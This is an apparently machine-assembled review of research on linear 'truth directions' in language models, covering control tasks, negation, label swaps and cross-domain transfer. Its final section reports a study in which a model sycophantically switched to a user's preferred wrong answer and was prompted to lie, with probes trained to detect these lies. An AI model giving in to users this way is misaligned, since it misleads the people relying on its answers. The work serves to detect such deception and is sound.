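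One way to count the bits needed is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For example, if there are 1,000 true-or-false labels and the first block contains 100, that block takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on it gives the correct value of every later label a probability of 0.9, each of those labels takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. The total is lower when a probe can learn the pattern from few examples, and stays close to 1,000 if the probe has to see nearly all the data before it predicts well.

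Description length distinguished real from random tags where accuracy failed. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, but the block method needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. On the first layer the gap was wider, at 96 kilobits against 515. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the control task for most of them, but description length was always shorter for the real task. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that take more bits than they save, gave similar results. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units feeding the last two layers of the probe for real tags, and 272 and 260 for control tags.

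For a truth probe, the result would depend on the order in which Alice sends the statements. If she shuffles all the domains together, the first block contains examples from each, so a sum of domain-specific directions can soon compress the rest. If she sends one domain at a time, such a sum doesn't help at the start of a new domain, whereas a shared direction would compress it from the first statement. Sending one domain at a time therefore amounts to testing the probe on a series of held-out domains.

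### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which suggests that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running three methods on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Two of the methods were logistic regression and a small neural network. The third, their own, trains a set of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

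| Method | Real tags, trained model | Control tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Control tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Small network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on the control task fell for every method when the weights were random, even though the probes were the same, so this accuracy must depend on the activations as well as the probe. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but it also learned the least from the random model, where its accuracy on the real tags was barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag.

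Hewitt and Liang already give part of the reply when they discuss ELMo. They attribute the difference between its layers to how easily a probe can recognise words in each, and they compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. It remains a fair way to compare two ordinary probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers or models need more care, and conditional probing was designed partly for them. Prompting is a special case because it changes the model's computation, and so can use the trained model's own abilities to memorise.

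### What selectivity can show about a truth probe

A control task for truth needs something that recurs across statements, as words do. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply the method to properties of whole sentences. One possibility is to give all statements about a city the same randomly chosen label. A probe that predicted these labels well for new statements about the same cities would be recognising the cities. This would be a useful check on a neural network such as Azaria and Mitchell's, although testing on a different topic from the training data already gave them some protection, because memorising cities helps a classifier little with statements about chemical elements.

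Even a perfect selectivity score would not show whether a probe found a single truth direction or created one. For example, the probe (1, 1) adds separate truth directions for cities and arithmetic. It works on new statements and would do badly if each city had a random label, so it passes tests of memorisation.

Work on grammar has tested a probe's power separately from how the model encodes categories. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report a selectivity of 33 points for their part-of-speech probe (96% on real tags, 63% on random ones) and treat it only as a check that the probe is not too powerful. To test whether a model encodes two categories together, which selectivity cannot show, they subtracted the average activation of one category from the activations of the other and measured the drop in accuracy. Subtracting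 the average for auxiliary verbs, such as "has", lowered accuracy on other verbs by 53%, while subtracting the average for other verbs lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%.

### Flipping the labels of whole domains

A control that fits the question would assign the random labels by domain. Researchers would swap "true" and "false" throughout a randomly chosen half of the domains, train a single linear probe on all the domains, test it on new statements from the same domains with the same swaps, and repeat with other random halves. A probe that depends on a shared direction cannot fit the swapped labels as easily as the real ones, but a probe that adds up separate directions can, because it can subtract the directions for the swapped domains instead of adding them.

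Suppose first that the model has separate markers for the two domains, as in the (1, 1) example, and swap the labels of the sums. The probe (1, −1) then fits the labels perfectly. It gives a score of 1 to true city statements and to false sums, which are now labelled true, and a score of −1 to false city statements and to true sums, which are now labelled false.

Now suppose that the model marks truth with the first number in both domains and the subject with the second, +1 for cities and −1 for sums. The direction (1, 0) fits the original labels. After the swap, the statements labelled "true" are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those labelled "false" are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each label occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right.

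An accuracy of 75% therefore indicates failure in this case, but a researcher who expected 50% could mistake it for partial success. Computing the AUROC within each domain and then averaging is safer. A probe with only a shared direction to work with ranks statements correctly in half of the domains and in reverse in the other half, so the average is 0.5.

The control also settles something that the earlier worked example left open: whether the strength g of the shared direction is zero, when the strength s of the domain-specific directions is unknown. If half the domains have swapped labels, their shared parts cancel when the difference-of-means probe averages over the pool. What remains is

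w = (s/k)(±v₁ ± v₂ ± … ± vₖ)

with a minus sign for every swapped domain, and the AUROC on the swapped labels is

AUROC = Φ(√(2s²/k))

The shared strength g no longer appears. The table compares a model that has a shared direction (g = 1, s = 3) with one that has no shared direction but stronger domain-specific ones (g = 0, s = 8.5).

| Domains in the pool | Shared direction, real labels | Shared direction, swapped labels | No shared direction, real labels | No shared direction, swapped labels |
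|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With forty domains, the real labels give 0.94 for the first model, which has a shared direction, and 0.97 for the second, which does not. Someone who saw only these figures might guess the reverse. Swapping the labels lowers the first model's figure to 0.75 and leaves the second's at 0.97. One can also recover g from the first model's two figures. Φ takes those values at 1.565 and 0.671. The squares of these arguments differ by 2, and g² is half that difference, or 1.

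With four domains the control is nearly useless, because separate directions are strong enough to fit either set of labels whether or not a shared one exists. A good fit to swapped labels therefore means that the pooled probe's success is no evidence for a shared direction, though one may still exist. In the four-domain case with g = 1, the probe trained on real labels would still have an AUROC of 0.78 on a new domain, so testing on a held-out domain could detect a shared direction that the swap missed. The pool of seven domains that Ying and colleagues used may well be too small for a clear result, but trying the control on it would take little compute, since there are only 35 ways to swap three domains out of seven.

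A large drop would be more informative because it would show that the pooled probe relies on something the domains share, whether truth or a confounder.

The control also requires a linear probe, because a neural network or a mixture of several probes can detect a statement's domain from its activation and reverse the answer in swapped domains. Either could fit any pattern of swaps, even in a model with a perfect shared direction.

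### Why a probe might fit swapped labels anyway

With swapped labels, the probe has to learn an exclusive or (XOR), because a statement is labeled "true" if it is true or belongs to a swapped domain, but not both. A model has no obvious reason to compute such combinations. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, nevertheless found that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of features with no evident connection, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". A commenter tried something similar on another model, using the sentiment of product reviews, and got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the XOR, by classifying three of the four feature combinations correctly.

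Another commenter suggested that these XORs arise incidentally. If a model represents one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe can pick up the difference. Suppose that true city statements differ from false ones by a vector a, and that true sums differ from false ones by a slightly different vector b. The average of a and b is a direction for truth in both domains. Half their difference, (a − b)/2, is a direction along which truth has opposite signs in the two domains, which is what a probe needs to fit the swapped labels. The XOR direction is therefore the domain-specific part of the truth signal. It may be small, but a probe with large enough weights can still use it if there is little noise along it.

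For this reason, the penalty on large weights matters. In a toy network, *Compressed Computation* (2025) worked out the weights a probe needs to read a feature and to read the XOR of two features. The weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long. A penalty on large weights therefore pushes a probe towards the plain feature, which may help explain why probes generalise at all when so many XORs are available. In the label-swap control, a strong penalty would lower the scores on swapped labels more than those on real labels. A researcher should use the same penalty for both and report how the gap between the two scores changes as the penalty varies.

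No published study appears to have run this control on truth probes with a pool of many domains. Marks ran a similar test with two, statements about cities with and without the word "not". He probed LLaMA-2-13B for the XOR of truth and the presence of "not", which is equivalent to swapping the labels of all the negated statements. The probe did well, but the resulting label is "true" whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence denies it, and a model could easily represent that. If the domains were unrelated, such as cities and arithmetic, swapping labels would not have this problem.

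Neuroscientists use a more thorough version. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded neurons in two monkeys during a task with eight conditions. They trained a linear classifier on each of the 35 ways to divide the conditions into two equal groups. In one monkey, nearly all the divisions were readable while the visual cue was on the screen, including many that had no meaning in the task. The researchers then trained classifiers on some conditions and tested them on others. In this monkey, a classifier for the cue's shape still worked on the unseen conditions. During the same period, a classifier for the rule that the cue stood for (repeat the last choice or switch) fell to chance, although the rule had been readable when the training data included all the conditions.

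## Experiments that train on one kind of statement and test on another

Fascianelli and colleagues tested their classifiers on conditions missing from the training data. The same test for a truth probe is to train it on one kind of statement, such as city facts, and test it on another, such as arithmetic. Researchers have most often studied a narrower case, in which they train on plain statements and test on statements that contain "not". Early probes labelled the statements with "not" less accurately than chance.

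### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists call accuracy on conditions left out of training "cross-condition generalisation performance". Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured it in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images and nothing for the other two. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without warning. Nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or context, applied, so the monkeys could infer it only from recent trials.

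Suppose a researcher records many neurons in two contexts, each with and without a reward, and wants to read the context from their firing. If each of these four conditions has its own random pattern of firing, a linear decoder trained on trials from all four will still read the context on new trials, because a flat boundary can separate any two of the patterns from the other two. But a decoder trained only on rewarded trials will on average be at chance on unrewarded ones. It can do better only if the patterns are related across conditions, for example if they cluster by context, or if they lie at the corners of a square with context along one side and reward along the other.

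A decoder can transfer well on one split of training and test conditions by chance, so Bernardi and colleagues averaged over all such splits and compared the result with that for randomly placed patterns. In the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, decoders for several variables, including context, generalised to the test conditions. Linear decoders could also separate the conditions into two groups in many other ways. Both properties hold when four conditions form a slightly distorted square, with opposite sides nearly parallel but the corners not all in one plane. A model's activations could likewise contain a shared truth direction and still let a probe fit labels when true and false labels are swapped in half of the domains.

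### How "not" defeated the early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifier for LLaMA-30B and reproduced its success on unseen topics. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of percentage accuracy over three late layers, using the best of ten probes at each layer.

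| Test topic | Plain statements | Negated statements, plain training data only | Negated statements, with negations of the other topic added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

The training data for the last column also included the plain versions of the test statements, so it covered every fact in the test. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in even slightly different ones.

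Marks and Tegmark suggested a candidate feature they call "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, so the feature is strong in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". The probability of the text follows the same pattern. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was strongly positive for plain city facts and Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions.

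If this is the problem, adding the opposite of each training statement should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that it did. A probe trained on plain and negated city facts correctly labelled 96% of negated Spanish translations on LLaMA-2-13B and 99% on LLaMA-2-70B, according to figures collected in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). But the probe might have improved simply because its training data now included the word "not".

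Their experiment with numbers is harder to explain away. A probe trained on statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly on LLaMA-2-13B, and 55% on LLaMA-2-70B. The near-total reversal on the smaller model could happen without any representation of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* reports 0% for a classifier given only the wording, presumably because it learned that a large first number means "true". Training on both kinds of comparison removes this cue, and it also improved the probe's average accuracy on the other datasets, which don't involve numbers. The added statements contained no "not" and no cities, so they must have helped by removing something misleading rather than by giving the probe a direction for either.

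### The algebra of negation

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth moves activations along two directions, one that ignores negation and one that reverses with it. Leaving out noise and the average activation for each topic, the activation of a statement is

x = τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-dependent direction. The coefficient of t_P, τp, is the combination of truth and "not" that Marks read from LLaMA-2-13B. For city facts, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named. Close association between the city and the country would follow the same pattern.

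Among plain statements, true and false activations differ along t_A = t_G + t_P. Among negated ones, they differ along t_N = t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements is therefore w = t_G + t_P, and it gives a negated statement the score

τ (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel whatever the angle between t_G and t_P, so the result depends only on their lengths. If t_G is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. If the lengths are equal, it performs at chance on them, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements averages t_A and t_N, which cancels t_P and leaves w = t_G.

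The next table gives the AUROCs when t_G and t_P are perpendicular and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, as in the earlier worked example.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Plain training, plain test | Plain training, negated test | Balanced training, either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

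The score on plain statements is 1.00 in every row, so it gives no warning of what will happen on negated ones.

The share of negated statements in the training data matters a great deal. If that share is q, the probe is w = t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 plain ones, so q was about 3%. A difference-of-means probe trained on that mixture would keep 93% of t_P, and in the first row of the table its AUROC on negated statements would still be 0.03. Negated statements would have to make up 37.5% of the training data for the probe to reach chance. Their own probes improved more than this, perhaps because a neural network can treat negated statements separately. But their disappointing result after adding negations is only weak evidence that the model lacks a general truth direction, because so few of the training statements were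 negated.

### When t_G is more than an average

Negation is the clearest case of diverse training data removing a confounder. But the decomposition into t_G and t_P does not show that the model has a general truth direction, because any two vectors can be written as the sum and difference of two others. Suppose plain and negated statements had separate markers, like cities and arithmetic in the (1, 1) example, so that t_A = (1, 0) and t_N = (0, 1). Then t_G = (½, ½) and t_P = (½, −½). Here t_G is the (1, 1) probe at half the length, and pooling would have created it.

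In that case t_G and t_P have equal lengths, so a probe trained only on plain statements is at chance on negated ones. If it does better than chance, t_A and t_N must point partly the same way, and the probe cannot have learned the common part from negated statements, because it was not trained on any. Success on negated statements is therefore much better evidence of a shared direction when the probe was trained only on plain statements than when it was trained on both.

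In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in four forms (plain and negated, true and false), fitted the directions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on held-out facts. The direction fitted on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G had 0.954 on negated ones. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If t_A and t_N are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Vicidomini also looked for the axis along which the two members of each true–false pair differ most, without labelling which pairs were negated. That axis had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with t_P and 0.16 with t_G.

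The score of 0.954 does not establish that the model has a general truth direction. The sum of two equally long vectors has a positive dot product with both of them unless they are exact opposites, so with little enough noise, t_G would separate true from false in both kinds of statement even if the model had no general marker of truth. The same caution applies to a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, on which *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for t_G within plain statements and again within negated ones. Scores like these establish only the weak claim, that some direction works on the whole pool.

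### Deeper layers and larger models

Later experiments have found models and layers where probes trained only on plain statements also work on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain city facts were nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. On negated city facts, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but they generalised well in the middle layers.

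Their measurements of t_G and t_P fit this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If these shares are proportional to squared length, t_P was almost twice as long as t_G, as in the first row of the table. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their analysis, each accounted for about a third. After that, t_G's share grew and t_P's shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

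Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. Plain and negated city facts separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction. In terms of the algebra, t_P is longer than t_G at first, equal to it in length at the perpendicular stage, and shorter by the end. Only the aligned stage supports a shared direction. At the perpendicular stage, analyzing that layer alone could not distinguish a truth direction mixed with an association direction from two separate markers.

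Depth does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model and still got accuracies below 50%. They used an older model and non-linear probes, and they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Nobody has worked out which of these differences caused the low accuracies.

The model itself probably matters. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred for

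- none of the six topics on Llama-2-7B;
- four topics on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B;
- five topics on Llama-3.1-70B;
- all six on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

The type of probe made little difference except on the weakest models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. They argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

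They set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also probed each model only at the layer where true and false statements separated best. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched. Probes at a later layer might have transferred on all six topics. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come from how far each model had processed the statements by the chosen layer.

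Bao and colleagues also asked whether the truth direction might be "an artifact constructed by the truthfulness probe". They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. This rules out that the probes worked out the answers from the untrained network's activations. It doesn't show whether pooling data assembles a direction from several others, because separate markers for each domain would also come from the model's training and disappear with random weights.

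### From arithmetic to cities

Plain and negated city facts have the same subject matter, so transfer between them is weak evidence that a probe detects truth in general. Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", where the false answers were wrong by at most 10. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 across plain city statements, negated ones, and pairs of plain ones joined by "and".

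This is some of the best evidence for a shared direction, because the probe's training data contained no statements about cities and none with the word "not". The AUROC averaged 0.96 over three tests and cannot exceed 1, so it was at least 0.88 on the negated statements. Those statements came from Marks and Tegmark, and the true ones among them tend to be less probable text than the false ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probable text should therefore have ranked the false statements above the true ones.

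A probe's success on a new domain is evidence for a shared truth direction only to the extent that the old and new domains do not share a confounder. The most convincing tests use domains where the suspected confounder's correlation with truth reverses, as it does for text probability when statements are negated. Such tests can exclude only the confounders their designers thought of. For example, a probe that detected what educated people accept would still pass the negation test.

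Other transfers failed. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore did separate true from false five-city statements to some degree, but along a direction that the two-city probe had not found. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model evaluates the two-city statements as two separate facts, without counting. They note that harder statements are also longer, so they cannot be sure that difficulty caused the failure.

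A shared direction can exist despite failures like these and the nearly perpendicular probes that Azizian and colleagues found, because the domain-specific part of a probe can dominate, as the earlier worked example showed. The first row of the negation table is a more extreme case, with an AUROC of 0.03 even though t_G is present and a balanced pool recovers it. A failure does show that this probe, trained on these data, will not work on that domain, which may be all that matters to someone who wants to use it.

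### Context, instructions and conversations

The text around a statement can change a probe's output even when the statement stays the same. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 and OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on pairs of sentences in which the first, the premise, is relevant to the second. One set includes a premise stating that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture, followed by a sentence stating that "The children are wet" is correct. A probe that tracks truth in context should rate the second sentence as more likely to be true when it follows the premise.

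The probes generally responded to premises, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too. To measure this, Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, then divided the resulting change in the probe's output by the change the real premise caused. For example, if the real premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, the error is one third.

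They also replaced "correct" with "incorrect" after the premise, which exposes an ambiguity in what a truth probe should measure. A denied premise should stop supporting the conclusion if the model's representation of truth depends on what the text says, but the denial should make no difference if it depends on what the model has learned about the premise. No probe can meet both expectations, and the errors varied with the layer, the model and the data. A direction fitted to isolated statements may therefore track truth in the world in some contexts and truth according to the text in others.

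An instruction can change the geometry even more. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for bare statements with activations for the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For plain, negated and joined statements about cities, the probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular. The result held when they ended both prompts with the same punctuation mark. But probes trained with differently worded instructions, some asking for "true" or "false" and others for "yes" or "no", were closely aligned.

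One possible reason is that an activation just before an answer contains the answer the model is about to give, while an activation at the end of a bare statement may not. The two probes might then be detecting different things that happen to agree whenever the model answers correctly. The probes' scores on each other's activations are more informative than the angle between the probes, but those scores were mixed. Probes for single-operation sums lost only some accuracy when moved from bare statements to the question format, while probes for plain and negated city facts failed badly at some layers but not at others. Adding an instruction to both training and test data improved the transfer from arithmetic to cities, raising the single-operation probe's average AUROC on the three kinds of city statement from 0.96 to 1.0.

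*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* describes a transfer failure whose cause is easier to identify. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes each statement. They trained linear probes on the bare statements and always tested on a topic left out of the training data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, the probes transferred well to conversations that ended with the statement, but poorly when small talk followed it. Training on short conversations instead of bare statements did not help, and neither did the classifier that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation.

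The probe read only the last token, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens guessed that after some small talk, this token no longer had much information about the earlier falsehood. They ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed request to consider whether it contained a lie. Transfer to the longer conversations improved greatly, but transfer between the short formats got slightly worse. A request to count the letters in the conversation also helped, but less, so part of the original failure came from the conversations having different endings.

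## Experiments that train one probe on many kinds of statement

A probe trained on one kind of statement may fail on another because it relies too much on features specific to the first. Training on many kinds at once should reduce this problem. But a probe trained this way can succeed on its training domains by adding up separate directions, so it matters a lot whether the test domain was included in training.

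### Forty-one datasets and three held-out tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, such as question answering, sentiment analysis and summarisation, each with correct and incorrect answers. They trained a probe on 14 tasks (41 datasets) and tested it on the other three (eight datasets), which were short factual questions, news summaries, and choosing how a passage continues. They chose the probe's settings using only the training tasks.

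The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the eight test datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat. Chance accuracy is 50%. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets, none from the test task | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same 41, plus the other datasets from the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 |
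| All 49 datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Accuracy on the held-out tasks generally rose as the number of training tasks grew from 1 to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, and 10 worked about as well as 800.

The second and last rows show that adding the test dataset to the pool raised the difference-of-means probe's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Nearly all of the probe's performance on these datasets therefore came from something they share with other tasks. If the probe had been a sum of unrelated directions, its accuracy on tasks outside the pool would have been close to chance.

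Logistic regression gained 9.8 points, and more than half of that gain came from the two summarisation datasets. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, so a probe trained on them may have learned to recognise its style. Style seems unlikely to explain the held-out results, even though GPT-4 also wrote wrong answers for several datasets in the training pool. The two probes trained on the 41 datasets averaged 70.0% and 69.4% on the four test datasets with GPT-4's wrong answers, and 68.5% and 71.5% on the four whose wrong answers came with the dataset.

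The training and test tasks may overlap. The pool includes versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with the short answers rewritten as full sentences, and Liu and colleagues do not mention removing questions that appear in both the pool and the test sets. Without these two datasets, the averages rise slightly, to 69.8% and 72.2%, so they did not inflate the result.

A bigger problem is that the improvement over training on TruthfulQA alone may be partly due to the classification threshold. The probes classified an answer as correct if its score was above zero. The difference-of-means probe trained on TruthfulQA had an accuracy of exactly 50.00% on one test dataset, which is what a probe gets when it gives every answer the same label. It might still have scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones, which AUROC would measure but accuracy doesn't. The increase in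 accuracy from 51% to 70% therefore probably overstates how much the direction improved.

The result is also not a single direction in the residual stream. The attention step in each layer of this model has 32 parts, called heads, which each output 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues tested all 1,024 heads, picked the best one or two for each training dataset, and trained the probe on their joined outputs. This makes it easy for the probe to combine a separate detector for each dataset. Success on the held-out tasks still requires something shared across tasks, but it could be spread over many heads and layers. When the researchers compared the two methods on smaller pools, probes that read whole layers from the residual stream scored at least three points lower.

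Another of their experiments suggests that the direction has some significance for the model. They fine-tuned the model to judge answers in the training tasks, then applied the original probes to the fine-tuned model's activations without retraining them. Accuracy on the held-out tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for difference of means. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened the signal along a direction that already existed in the model.

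### Seven tasks in which the model makes its own mistakes

Azizian and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, covering factual recall, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model labeled each answer correct or incorrect, and the probes were trained to predict these labels. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but two other models and an earlier layer gave similar results.

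Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity of over 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Azizian and colleagues describe the rest as nearly orthogonal, but that is a loose description, because a similarity below 0.5 can still be far above chance. These activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random vectors usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. In the worked example, two truth vectors with a similarity of 0.5 would have a shared part as strong as the part specific to each domain.

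They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the remaining dimensions, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. But when several dimensions contain the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can determine which. Two sparse probes could therefore use different dimensions to read the same signal.

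In the more relevant test, they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they left out, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on that task. They then used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, and this also scored lower than the seventh task's own probe. They take this as direct evidence that each task's direction lies outside the space spanned by the others.

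The direction found by a held-out domain's own probe lies at least partly outside the span of the other domains' probes, but this is compatible with a shared direction. In the worked example with a shared strength of 1 and a domain-specific strength of 3, a probe trained on six domains has an AUROC of 0.81 on the seventh, and no reweighting of the six separate probes does better. The seventh domain's own probe has an AUROC of 1.00. A test for a shared direction should compare the held-out score with chance rather than with the score of the domain's own probe.

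In another experiment, they again used probes trained on the other six tasks, and adjusted each probe's threshold with a technique called conformal prediction to limit how many wrong answers it accepted as correct. With the standard version of the technique, the probes accepted 56% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, averaged over the held-out tasks. The two rates would be equal at chance, so the probes had learned something that carried over, though not enough to be dependable. In the worst fifth of cases, they accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers.

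Azizian and colleagues trained a more powerful probe, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a gate that chose among them for each input. On a held-out task, the mixture did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when they used the held-out task to choose the mixture's settings.

As mentioned earlier, they also took the match between the pooled probe and the sum of the separate probes as a sign that the directions are nearly perpendicular. This gets the geometry wrong. Consider two domains with truth vectors of equal length and a cosine similarity of c, with equal noise in every direction. Relative to the noise, the sum of the two vectors separates true from false

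√((1 + c)/2)

times as well as each domain's own vector does. The factor is 0.71 if the vectors are perpendicular, 0.87 if c is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. Overlap therefore helps, and only vectors that point in opposing directions interfere.

The probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than each task's own probe, which is, if anything, evidence against perpendicular directions. Combining seven perpendicular vectors of equal length would multiply the separation between true and false statements by 1/√7, or 0.38, enough to reduce an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.65. The loss could be smaller if activations from one task hardly vary along the other tasks' directions, so the result does not rule out perpendicular directions.

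### A probe that fits facts and lies

Ying and colleagues combined statements of fact with two kinds of lie. The factual statements cover five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

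Some of this transfer may come from how the data was made. For every type except ethics, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made false versions of them by the same few methods, such as adding "not" or changing a number. Each claim in these types also appeared as a reply to "Please tell me a fact." Any trace the alterations leave would therefore accompany falsehood in all four types. The ethical statements came from another dataset and used another format, so transfer between them and the other types is better evidence.

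To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred one answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest cases, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

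In the other set of lies, which the researchers call "expectation-inverted", the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers then supplied true and false statements as its responses, and counted the true ones as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

Probes trained on facts had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on factual statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. But one probe trained on all seven domains did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. The paper concludes that the model has domain-general truth directions, which the single-domain probes had failed to find.

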